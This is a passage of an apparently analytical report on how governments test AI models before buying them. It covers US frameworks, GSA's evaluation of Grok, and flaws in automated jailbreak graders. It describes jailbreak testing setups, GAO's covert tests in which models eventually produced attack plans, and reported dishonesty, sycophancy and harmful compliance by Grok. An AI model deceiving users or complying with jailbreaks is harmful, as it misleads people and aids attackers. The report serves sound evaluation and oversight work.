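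Under its agreement with GSA, NIST promised guidelines for assessing systems before deployment and tools for measuring them afterwards. GSA also promised checklists for other agencies and help choosing and interpreting benchmarks. Neither agency's announcement contains test results or thresholds, and as of early December 2026, neither agency appeared to have published any guidelines or checklists under the agreement. Their work could eventually give agencies a shared method, but buyers can't rely on it yet.

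### Testing frontier models before release

A separate federal scheme covers the most capable new models, often called frontier models, before release. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up this voluntary scheme, which uses classified benchmarks to measure a model's ability to carry out cyber operations. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the government then asks participating developers for access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

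This scheme has something like a numerical threshold, but a high score is a cause for concern, unlike a high pass rate on a set of refusal tests. It means the model has cyber capabilities that could be dangerous in the wrong hands. The test doesn't measure how easy the model is to jailbreak, so the result gives a purchasing department little evidence about whether the model will protect the department's files.

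Under the framework, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the right expertise to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and work for the agencies involved, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government officials would still make the final decision.

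The secrecy is also in dispute. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was agreeing secret safety measures with AI companies while lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" strategy. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported that by early September federal agencies faced a lawsuit and the campaign group Protect Democracy had criticised the testing framework. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

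The framework may also be less voluntary than it looks. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October 2026, argues that the framework has become a licensing system in practice. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks.

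Keeping some of the material secret is reasonable, because cyber tests can contain working attacks and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to score below the threshold. But these reasons apply mainly to the questions, and much less to who qualifies as a trusted partner, how the agencies check for mistakes or what kinds of evidence they consider. The proposed independent assessors would help with errors even if every test stayed classified, although the public would still have to trust the assessors' findings.

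### Guidance on automated tests

NIST has also drafted guidance on running automated tests well. It released the first public draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until March 31. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces the draft, states that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". NIST recommends them as a common tool that may be particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, as many purchasing departments are.

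The guide is voluntary. NIST does not appear to have issued a final version as of December 2026, and an international document from July still links to the initial draft.

That document is *Best Practice*, written by the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Singapore and the European Union. It is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It excludes red-team testing, including automated tests of whether a model refuses. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in certain ways, the interpretation of results and, largely, tests of agents. It therefore gives evaluators good advice on measuring what a model can do, but much less on measuring how well it resists attack.

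Some of the advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science applies to red-teaming. The Network warns that automation can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can score easily instead of the property they care about. It recommends checking automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample, and describes automated tests as useful for screening alongside periodic human review. It also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evidence that evaluation results are reproducible and hold outside the test. Developers have to provide that evidence, though, and the code doesn't cover which model a government department should buy.

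### The United Kingdom and Singapore

Under the UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers should test the security of AI systems before release, and the organisations that operate them should test again before deployment. The code recommends using independent security testers with skills suited to AI. Central government departments must publish records of certain algorithmic tools under a separate transparency standard, but these records mainly describe what a tool does and how officials use it. The UK's AI Security Institute provides free testing software, Inspect, which includes many public benchmarks.

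Singapore has concentrated on testing finished applications. Its media and technology regulator, IMDA, publishes a voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, and its AI Verify Foundation offers testing software called Moonshot. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, citing the kit, notes that the right measure depends on the purpose. A company that uses AI to screen job applicants may care most about not missing strong candidates, or about filtering out unqualified ones, and the same system could score well on one measure and badly on the other. Similarly, a government department might accept some unnecessary refusals from an assistant to prevent leaks.

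Both countries thus give buyers more practical help with testing than a model card does, but neither sets a general pass mark.

| Rule or guidance | Does it require attacks on the model? | Who tests? | Pass mark | Are results public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMB M-25-21, on use | No, though it requires testing for high-impact AI | Agency, or vendor with agency data | None | No, but summaries of waivers are |
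| OMB M-25-22, on buying | No, though agencies must test where practicable | Agency, or vendor under close monitoring | None, but an agency may set one | No duty to publish |
| OMB M-26-04, on bias | No, but agencies may ask about red-teaming | Mostly the vendor | None | No duty to publish |
| GSA's AI clause | No, but the government may run automated tests | Government | None in the testing provision | No duty to disclose methods in the March draft |
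| FedRAMP | No, the penetration test targets the cloud service | Independent assessor | None for jailbreaks | Authorisations are, full reports aren't |
| Defence act, section 1533 | Framework due in June 2027 | Pentagon team | None yet | Not settled |
| Executive Order 14409 | No, it measures cyber capability | National security agencies | Classified threshold | No |
| UK security code | Recommends security testing | Developer and operator, ideally with independent testers | None | No duty to publish |
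| Singapore's starter kit | Voluntary guidance on testing | Developer or deployer | None | No duty to publish |

None of these rules makes a pass rate sufficient for buying or deploying a model. An American agency may require a minimum pass rate in a contract, but it has to choose the tests and the minimum itself. An official still has to sign to accept the remaining risk if the use is high-impact.

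## What happened when the US General Services Administration tested Grok?

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. It also answers users on X, Musk's social network, where it posted antisemitic and pro-Hitler messages in July 2025. About a week later, xAI began offering Grok to federal agencies and the Pentagon gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million, according to CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok's newest model is a huge mistake*. GSA had already begun testing Grok by then.

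### How GSA tested model families

Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said in an August 2025 interview for FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate*, "We approve model families based on their passing of these evaluation sets." GSA evaluated Grok 3 and Grok 4 together as one family. The tests covered performance and harms such as hate speech. FedScoop linked the work to a tool called ViolentUTF, but GSA didn't say whether it used others.

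Whitman wanted to test Grok under three conditions. In the first, the model has no system prompt, so any safe behaviour has to come from its safety training. In the second, it has an ordinary system prompt, which is closer to how a department would run it. In the third, it has a "negative" system prompt, presumably one that pushes it towards bad behaviour. If a model does well only in the second condition, its safety depends on a prompt that an operator could leave out or rewrite.

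Grok's July messages came after someone apparently added an instruction to its system prompt to "not shy away" from certain claims. A change on the supplier's side was enough to produce the messages without an attacker jailbreaking the model.

Whitman didn't say how GSA weighed the three conditions. He planned to take the results to a safety board and ask whether the model family met its standards, so despite the word "passing", the decision seems to have depended on the board's judgement rather than a fixed score. GSA's *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* similarly describes a decision-making body, the EDGE Board, alongside an AI Safety Team. GSA does not appear to have published its prompts, scores or any threshold.

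In the same month, GSA launched USAi, its initially free platform for trying out models, without Grok. GSA said in FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now* that it treated all companies equally and that a model's absence wasn't "a final determination".

### Four sets of scores for one model

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 without the safety report that developers usually publish, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out. The first public scores therefore came from companies with testing products to promote: SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025), Holistic AI's *Proactive AI Governance Could've Helped the Grok 4 Launch* and Promptfoo's *Grok 4 Security Report* (2025). xAI's own scores followed in August, in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). The results ranged from almost 0% to 100%.

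| Tester | Prompts | Configuration | Share handled safely | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplxAI | More than 1,000 attack scenarios | No system prompt | 0.42% on safety, 0.30% on security | Sells a tool that strengthens system prompts |
| SplxAI | As above | Basic system prompt | 98.81% on safety, 90.74% on security | As above |
| SplxAI | As above | System prompt strengthened by its tool | 100% on safety, 93.60% on security | As above |
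| Holistic AI | Three sets of 100 | xAI's public programming interface, system prompt not stated | 10% of jailbreaks, 89% of standard harmful requests, 85% of openly malicious ones | Sells red-teaming |
| Promptfoo | More than 1,600 in 39 categories | Not stated | 28.2% on average | Promotes its own red-teaming software |
| xAI | Thousands of harmful requests in six languages, with and without jailbreaks | Refusal policy and jailbreak warning in the system prompt, plus input filters | 99% to 100% | Sells Grok |

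The system prompt explains much of the gap. SplxAI wrote one for a financial chatbot and compared Grok's results with and without it. A basic prompt raised the safety score by 98 percentage points. Other models also did badly without a system prompt, though not as badly as Grok. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 18% on safety and 34% on security.

SplxAI's perfect final score deserves less weight. Its tool rewrites the system prompt after each failure and retests until the model resists the original attacks, so the score partly measures how well the prompt stops the attacks it was written for. New attacks might succeed more often. SplxAI also has a commercial interest in the results, since an alarming first score and a perfect final score both help sell its product.

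xAI tested a well-protected configuration. It put its refusal policy in the system prompt and warned the model about jailbreaks, and it chose requests that showed clear intent to commit crimes, which are easier to recognise than ambiguous ones. xAI had an obvious interest in a good result. Even so, the result is plausible, because SplxAI measured almost 99% on safety with only a basic system prompt.

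The choice of attacks mattered too. Holistic AI found that Grok handled 85% of openly malicious requests safely but only 10% of jailbreaks. Averaging the three test sets would have given 61%, far from the result for any of them. Holistic AI's staff scored the replies by hand, so errors by an automated judge can't explain the difference.

Promptfoo counted more kinds of reply as failures than xAI's refusal test did, including profanity, political bias and unauthorised professional advice. This can't explain the whole gap, since Grok also passed only 11% of Promptfoo's tests on child exploitation. Promptfoo's exact figures may be unreliable, because its report gives the pass rate for "Security & Access Control" as 50% in one place and 77% in another.

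The outside tests date from July and xAI's model card from late August, and xAI may have improved Grok in between. Because the date, the prompts and the judge all differed, nobody can say how much each contributed to the remaining difference.

xAI's card also contains results that are less reassuring than its refusal scores. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious tasks for AI agents, Grok 4 went along with 14% of requests even though the testers used no jailbreaks. On MASK, which measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when it has a reason to lie, Grok 4 was dishonest on 43% of questions. A department that wanted to give Grok tools, or rely on its summaries, should pay more attention to these two figures than to a refusal score of nearly 100%.

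### The 42-cent agreement

According to FedScoop, two sources told WIRED they believed GSA had dropped a planned agreement with xAI because of Grok's hateful messages. Particle.news' *White House Pushes GSA to Restore Grok for Federal Use*, a summary of later WIRED reporting, describes an internal email in which GSA's leaders told staff that the White House wanted Grok back on the Multiple Award Schedule. Grok 3 and Grok 4 then reappeared on GSA's purchasing site.

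In FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation*, an unnamed GSA official said that the AI safety team and a group of data scientists had tried to reproduce the July failures in Grok 3 and Grok 4, find their cause and check for systematic bias. They gave their results to the Office of the Chief Data Officer, which decided that agencies could use Grok 4 within the safety team's guidelines. The official said GSA was still monitoring the model and running safety benchmarks.

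GSA announced the agreement in September 2025. Each agency could buy 18 months of Grok for 42 cents, and xAI would supply engineers to help install it. The price gave xAI little advantage, since OpenAI and Anthropic charged a dollar and others charged less.

The official said agencies could use the model "within guidelines," so it may still be unsafe outside them, and GSA doesn't appear to have published the guidelines. The agreement also covered Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model that the official didn't mention testing. GSA may have tested it separately or relied on results for other Grok models. Those results would be a weak basis for a decision about Grok 4 Fast, because a pass rate applies only to the tested configuration.

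GSA kept Grok off USAi after it signed the agreement. Fast Company's *Trump administration has yet to implement Elon Musk's Grok* attributed this to continuing safety tests. The agency was therefore offering other departments a model that it hadn't yet cleared for its own platform. This may be justified because a department that buys a model chooses its own safeguards and accepts its own risk, whereas GSA is responsible for how a model runs on USAi. But a small agency with no testers could easily take the agreement as proof that Grok was ready to use.

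GSA also suggested system prompts for government chatbots. The lines that Fast Company quoted are instructions to be honest and politically neutral. Such instructions could make a repeat of what happened in July less likely, but they don't address leaks of confidential files.

### The warning from inside GSA

In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* described a GSA report on Grok's safety that the agency's AI team had circulated to senior officials. According to the report, Grok's failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and weren't limited to unusual cases. Grok tended to comply with harmful requests when it lacked protections such as a careful system prompt.

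GSA does not appear to have published the report, so outsiders can't check how many prompts the team used or how often Grok failed. The finding matches SplxAI's, and it is compatible with the September decision because Grok could behave acceptably with safeguards and badly without them.

Futurism's *Dark Horse*, a summary of the same reporting, adds that GSA also considered Grok too sycophantic (eager to agree with users) and too easy to manipulate. People who had reviewed Grok in government told The Wall Street Journal that it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a system depends on. Counting how often a model refuses toxic requests does not measure these problems.

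Grok was still missing from USAi, largely because of the safety concerns. In the weeks before the article appeared, GSA staff were told to add xAI's logo to the site. They did, but users could still choose only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

Josh Gruenbaum, who ran GSA's purchasing arm, defended the agency's internal review as rigorous and said, "we followed established procedures and maintain our determination to keep it on schedule". "Schedule" seems to refer to the Multiple Award Schedule.

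GSA's head, Ed Forst, took the concerns to the White House, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk's Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings*, which summarises an article in The Times. The president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then called xAI. The company replied that it had a separate platform for government and was working on safety fixes. This is a serious defence, because a government version with its own safeguards might behave very differently from the chatbot on X. None of the four sets of published scores covers the government version, so they can't show whether it does.

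### Classified use at the Pentagon

The Pentagon agreed to allow Grok in classified settings the same week the newspaper's article appeared. The warnings came before that agreement, according to the article's opening lines, as quoted in Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026).

A much earlier warning came from a classified National Security Agency review in November 2024. People familiar with the review told The Wall Street Journal that it had identified security concerns with Grok that other models, including Anthropic's Claude, didn't share. Under the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office had also declined to pursue Grok, partly because it thought xAI hadn't done enough red-teaming. Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, stepped down in February 2026, partly because he felt that safety had become an afterthought, according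 to people familiar with the matter. His team had earlier circulated memos about Grok's problems.

Contract terms probably influenced the decision more than test results did. The Pentagon wanted to use models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because its rules forbid uses such as surveillance and weapons development, while xAI accepted. US officials had also found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. A model that refuses less may suit some military work better, and a test battery that rewards refusals would not measure this advantage.

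In a March letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon what testing it had done, whether it had made xAI address the concerns that GSA and the National Security Agency had raised, and how it would stop Grok from leaking military information (Warren, 2026). Even a very high pass rate for toxicity wouldn't show how the Pentagon would prevent such leaks.

Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) reported that in May, xAI became one of seven companies to deploy on the Pentagon's classified networks. A month later, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, stated under oath that a government version of Grok had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. Fields (2026), in *Pentagon AI chief*, notes that the administration submitted the statement to a court to defend an xAI data centre against a pollution lawsuit,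 so the government had a reason to stress Grok's value. The statement is evidence that the Pentagon relied on Grok in combat, but it does not show that Grok performed well.

On August 31, Grok went live on GenAI.mil, a platform for more than three million military staff, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it had cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest authorisation for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. An impact level, like FedRAMP authorisation, applies to the hosting environment and doesn't show how well the model resists attacks.

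### Civilian agencies and GAO's covert test

Civilian agencies made little use of the 42-cent offer. Reuters reviewed more than 400 AI uses with a named supplier in the government's 2025 inventory. Three involved xAI or Grok, compared with 234 that used OpenAI's technology. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that xAI had lost a bid at the Department of Veterans Affairs because Grok didn't meet the department's requirements.

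Grok's low use shows that few agencies treated GSA's agreement as a sufficient reason to adopt it, but doesn't prove that they had safety concerns. The inventory is incomplete and excludes the Pentagon, where many staff simply preferred other models, according to one source who spoke to Reuters.

The Energy Department was one agency that tried Grok, in a pilot at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where scientists work on nuclear weapons. Staff used it to answer questions, summarise material and draft documents. *The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) found that the department's own inventory still listed the testing and impact assessment as "in-progress". OMB's rules require an agency to finish both before it deploys a high-impact system, although some small pilots are exempt.

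In May 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A week later, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the department had removed its announcement.

GSA's own tests became more important in the meantime. GSA began charging for USAi in September 2026, and FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026) reports that GSA justifies the fee by saying it handles the purchasing and testing so that agencies "can just rapidly turn the key". An agency that accepts this offer relies on GSA's judgement that a model is fit to use. GSA's approval would then work much like a certificate, but without a published requirement or limits.

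In November, GAO released the results of tests it had run in the spring without telling the developers. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) explains that GAO staff tried to get each model separately to help plan an attack. All four resisted to some extent but eventually provided a plan. Outside experts judged the plans workable.

GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one of the companies. The company counted about a third of the replies as harmless answers, a third as refusals and the rest as redirections to something less harmful. By that count, nearly 100% of the responses would pass, even though GAO had obtained the plan it wanted.

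All four companies replied that their products had improved since the tests, and Anthropic objected to the comparison between models. GAO ran only one test on each model and didn't disclose which results were Grok's, so the results can't be used to rank Grok against the others. But they show that three well-known rivals, all of which GSA had admitted to USAi, could fail in the same way.

### Did officials override the tests?

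GSA's testers seem to have done their job. They tested Grok with and without safeguards, and their conclusion about unguarded configurations agrees with SplxAI's independent result. Any failure was probably in what officials did with the findings.

The evidence that officials overrode the safety findings is mixed. The White House wanted Grok back on the schedule before GSA announced its agreement with xAI, which is good reason to suspect pressure. But no public document shows that the Office of the Chief Data Officer changed its conclusion as a result. On USAi, the safety concerns prevailed at least until February 2026, even after staff had to add the logo. Gruenbaum's decision to keep Grok on the schedule despite the internal report suggests that GSA demanded less of a model it sold to other agencies than of one it ran itself. The Pentagon makes its own decisions about risk, so it could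 ignore GSA's findings without formally overruling anyone.

Branch, of the campaign group Public Citizen, argues that agencies adopted Grok faster than they reviewed its risks, and that its failures were foreseeable. Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* says the government went ahead despite its own staff's warnings. The Energy Department's unfinished assessment is good evidence for this view. Branch also relies heavily on the sexualised images of women and children that Grok produced on X in early 2026. These images are a strong reason to doubt xAI's safeguards in general, but they came from an image generator on a social network, which is configured very differently from a text assistant inside a department.

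In October 2025, Tech Policy Press' *The US Government's Use of Elon Musk's Grok AI* called for the government to publish the safety tests and red-teaming results behind GSA's decision. Publishing them would help, but the results alone wouldn't show whether officials had overridden them. GSA would also have to show what score it had required before it saw Grok's results, and in which of Whitman's three conditions.

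## Can the automated graders be trusted?

A pass rate depends on an automated grader's verdicts, so it can be wrong even when the attacks are well chosen. Automated graders make enough mistakes to distort the result, especially when real failures are rare. A buyer can correct for these mistakes only if people have graded some of the same responses.

### How judges decide

The simplest grader is a keyword rule, like those in early versions of PyRIT. It can check a response for a list of refusal phrases and count the attack as successful if it finds none. The rule is free and always grades the same response the same way, but a model can decline without using any of the listed phrases. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that responded to a request for fake news with a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla, then pointed out that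 it was false. A keyword rule counts that as a successful attack. Keyword rules are more useful for catching a leaked password or other known secret, although they will miss a paraphrase.

A safety classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort harmful text from harmless text. It typically errs by reacting to the subject of a reply. For example, OpenAI's moderation tool receives only the reply, and it flagged refusals because they mentioned the bomb the user had asked about. Classifiers also miss harms outside the categories their developers chose. OpenAI's tool has no category for misinformation, so it passed many fake news stories.

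A language-model judge follows a rubric, a set of written grading instructions that can be one line long or contain many rules. The judge can take the request into account and recognise a joke, but tone and fluency can mislead it.

These judges also use different definitions of failure. A keyword rule tests whether the model refused, while some rubrics test whether the reply could plausibly cause harm. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Many of the others used the definition that came with a borrowed dataset, classifier or rubric.

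### Comparing judges with people

Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on identical replies from two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3. One of the researchers graded 1,040 of the replies by hand and found 48 successful attacks. The results for four of the judges show how differently they can fail:

| Judge | Real successes caught, out of 48 | False alarms | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
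| Human grader | 48 | 0 | 4.6% |
| Keyword rule | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta's classifier) | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI's tool was the worst of these four judges and missed almost three-quarters of the real successes. Its attack success rate was still the closest to the human graders' rate, because its false alarms happened to offset its misses. A buyer who compared only these rates would have picked it.

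Simple agreement rates are also misleading. OpenAI's tool agreed with the human grader on 92% of replies, but a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed on 95%. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. OpenAI's tool scored 0.21, while the best judge, a language model given written criteria and asked for a yes-or-no verdict, scored 0.81.

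The attack success rate also depended on the cutoff. With one language-model judge, it was 4.6% when the team counted scores of 3 or more out of 5 as failures, and 1.3% when only a 5 counted. The human labels came from one person and the prompts from one English dataset, so these figures may not carry over to other tests.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a larger comparison, with human ratings of 6,642 replies to five kinds of attack on four models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, four widely used judges did little better than chance. Accuracy also depended on the combination of attack and model. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of one model's replies to plain requests and 58% of another's.

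People rated only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. The sample therefore left out the easy refusals, so the result doesn't mean that judges get half of all replies wrong. By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the flagged replies (22%) harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies. In Wan and colleagues' study, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, but the other 112 contained 39 of the 48 real successes. Together, these results suggest that judges are reliable on the easy replies and much less so on the ones that decide the failure rate.

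Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety* tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt, which gives the judge up to 10,000 chances to flag a harmless reply. In one comparison, this attack looked like the most effective, but it came last after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

Wrongly flagged replies can also distort a pass rate per goal. Suppose a battery collects 50 replies for each forbidden goal and counts the goal as failed if any reply is flagged. If the judge wrongly flags 3% of safe replies and its errors are independent, a model that never fails will appear to fail on about 78% of the goals (1 − 0.97⁵⁰). Real errors probably cluster on certain goals, which would lower that figure. Even so, a buyer shouldn't accept a pass rate per goal unless people have checked the flagged replies.

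Adding more judges has limited benefit. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the judges were nearly unanimous on some forbidden goals but still disagreed with the human raters. Keeping only the 41 goals that judges handled best raised average accuracy to 70% in the same study. A test limited to those goals would be easier to grade but would leave out the subtler harms that a buyer may care about.

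### Fluent but useless answers

A model can stop refusing and still give the attacker nothing of value. In 2024, Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT, a benchmark with its own judge, to stop researchers from counting such "empty" jailbreaks as successes. It improved on checking for refusals, but its judge doesn't look up whether an answer is correct. A version of this judge also flagged the replies in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, most of which people considered harmless.

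*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 154 answers in which models gave deliberately false information instead of refusing. A basic language-model judge counted 57.8% of these answers as successful attacks, and StrongREJECT counted 95.5%. The team's own method, which splits an answer into steps, checks each step against web sources and then checks their order, still counted 42.2%.

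The team then applied its method to multi-step answers that four public benchmarks had labelled as successful jailbreaks. The method rejected 51% of the sample from one benchmark, 35% from another and 22% from a third, but none from the fourth. The samples had only 49 to 77 answers each, and nobody independently checked which was right when the method and the original label disagreed. On 262 other answers with human labels, StrongREJECT matched the labels 92.0% of the time and the new method 91.6%, so the extra checking didn't improve agreement with people. The new method was also expensive, at about $200 for 1,000 answers.

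Whether a useless answer should count as a failure depends on what the buyer requires. If the buyer wants to know whether an attacker could get working instructions, a wrong answer is much less serious than a right one. If the model is required to refuse, a wrong answer is still a failure, and Wu and colleagues accept that some requests call for refusal whatever the quality of the answer. For a benefits chatbot, a fluent false answer may be the harm the department wants to prevent. The buyer therefore has to define failure before choosing the judge.

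### Correcting for the judge's errors

Two numbers describe a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. Its sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity, *Sp*, is the share of safe replies that it passes. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the judge will report a failure rate *q* of about:

*q* = *p*·*Se* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *Sp*)

Suppose a model fails on 1% of 10,000 attacks, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%. The judge flags 80 of the 100 real failures, but it also flags 3% of the 9,900 safe replies, which adds 297 false alarms. The reported failure rate is 3.8%, almost four times the true rate, and 79% of the flagged replies are false alarms. This happens because safe replies are so common that even a small error rate on them produces more false alarms than there are real failures.

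Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

*p* = (*q* + *Sp* − 1) ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a margin of error.

The correction is very sensitive to specificity when failures are rare. In the example, a specificity of 97% gives the correct failure rate of 1%. If the buyer believed the specificity was 96.5%, the corrected failure rate would be about 0.4%, and at 97.5% it would be 1.6%. At 96% the formula would give a negative number.

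To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people have to label a sample of replies that the judge has also graded. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, where *n* is the number of machine-graded replies, *m*₀ is the number of replies that people labelled safe and *m*₁ is the number that people labelled as failures:

variance = [*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)²·*Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *p*²·*Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

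The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of this variance. The table applies this formula to the example to show how much labelling the buyer would need. It also includes two ways of using people's time without the correction.

| Use of human graders | Replies they label | Margin around a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the judge's error rates from 200 safe replies and 50 failures | 250 | ±3.1 points |
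| Estimate them from 2,450 safe replies and 50 failures | 2,500 | ±1.0 point |
| Ignore the judge and grade a random sample | 380 | ±1.0 point |
| Check all 377 flagged replies and a random 500 of the rest | 877 | ±0.4 points |

These margins cover only sampling error, and they are rough because the samples contain so few failures. Even so, for the same precision, correcting the judge takes more than six times as many human labels as ignoring it. The reason, as Lee and colleagues show, is that a corrected judge has the greatest advantage over direct human grading when the true rate is near 50%, and the advantage disappears towards 0% or 100% unless the judge is extremely accurate. Models that a government would consider for sensitive work should have low failure rates, so the correction will often be a poor use of graders' time.

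For these models, the judge is more useful as a filter. People can check every reply it flags and a random sample of those it passes. The sample is necessary because the judge's misses are all among the replies it passed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* labelled only flagged replies, so it could correct for false alarms but not for misses.

A judge's published error rates don't remove the need for labelling. MLCommons reports that the judge in its draft jailbreak benchmark has a false safe rate of 17.1% and a false unsafe rate of 29.7%. If the judge had wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe replies during the test, no system could have had a reported failure rate much below that. Yet the benchmark's reference system had a reported failure rate of about 15%. MLCommons may have measured the errors on harder replies than the test usually produces, or it may define the rates differently. Either way, a buyer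 can't put these figures into the formula.

### Does a consistent judge rank models fairly?

Buyers who only want to know which of several models is safest could argue that a grader's errors don't matter if it makes the same errors for every model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists this consistency, along with scale, among the advantages of automated grading.

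The argument is correct if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for every model and add up to more than 100%. The reported rate then rises whenever the true rate rises, so the models are ranked correctly apart from sampling error. But grading errors shrink the gaps between models. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, a true gap of 10 points is reported as 7.7 points.

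But models write differently, and a judge may find one model's style harder to grade. Suppose model A fails on 2% of attacks and model B on 1%. The judge detects 80% of both models' failures, but it wrongly flags 1% of A's safe responses and 3% of B's, perhaps because B repeats the dangerous request when it refuses. The reported failure rates are 2.6% for A and 3.8% for B, so the safer model looks worse.

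Wan and colleagues found that two automated graders ranked Llama 2 and Llama 3 in opposite orders under the same attack. The human grader found similar failure rates, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. OpenAI's tool put Llama 2 at 3.5% and Llama 3 at 7.7%, mainly because it flagged Llama 3's refusals to help with weapons. The HarmBench classifier put Llama 2 at 4.4% and Llama 3 at 1.9%, because it missed Llama 3's fake news and fake reviews. The HarmBench gap could be due to chance once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

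Correcting the scores can make a ranking worse if the buyer measures the judge's errors on one model and applies them to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. The better model was 4.8 points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33 points. A different correction, using separate human labels for each model, restored the right order but exaggerated the lead to about 15 points. The questions tested knowledge rather than safety, but the correction works the same way on safety scores and has the same weakness.

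Large differences in scores are safer to rely on than small ones. With all eight of Wan and colleagues' judges, an attack that alters a model's internal workings had a far higher measured success rate than one that adds text to the prompt, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points. A buyer can therefore use an automated judge to rule out a model that does far worse than the others. If the leading bids are a few points apart, people need to label replies from each model before the buyer relies on the ranking.

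### Toxicity classifiers

A buyer who wants to compare this year's result with last year's also needs a judge that stays the same over time. Perspective API, the best-known toxicity classifier, has changed. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 to help websites moderate comments. By 2023, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to help evaluate their models' output, according to Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023).

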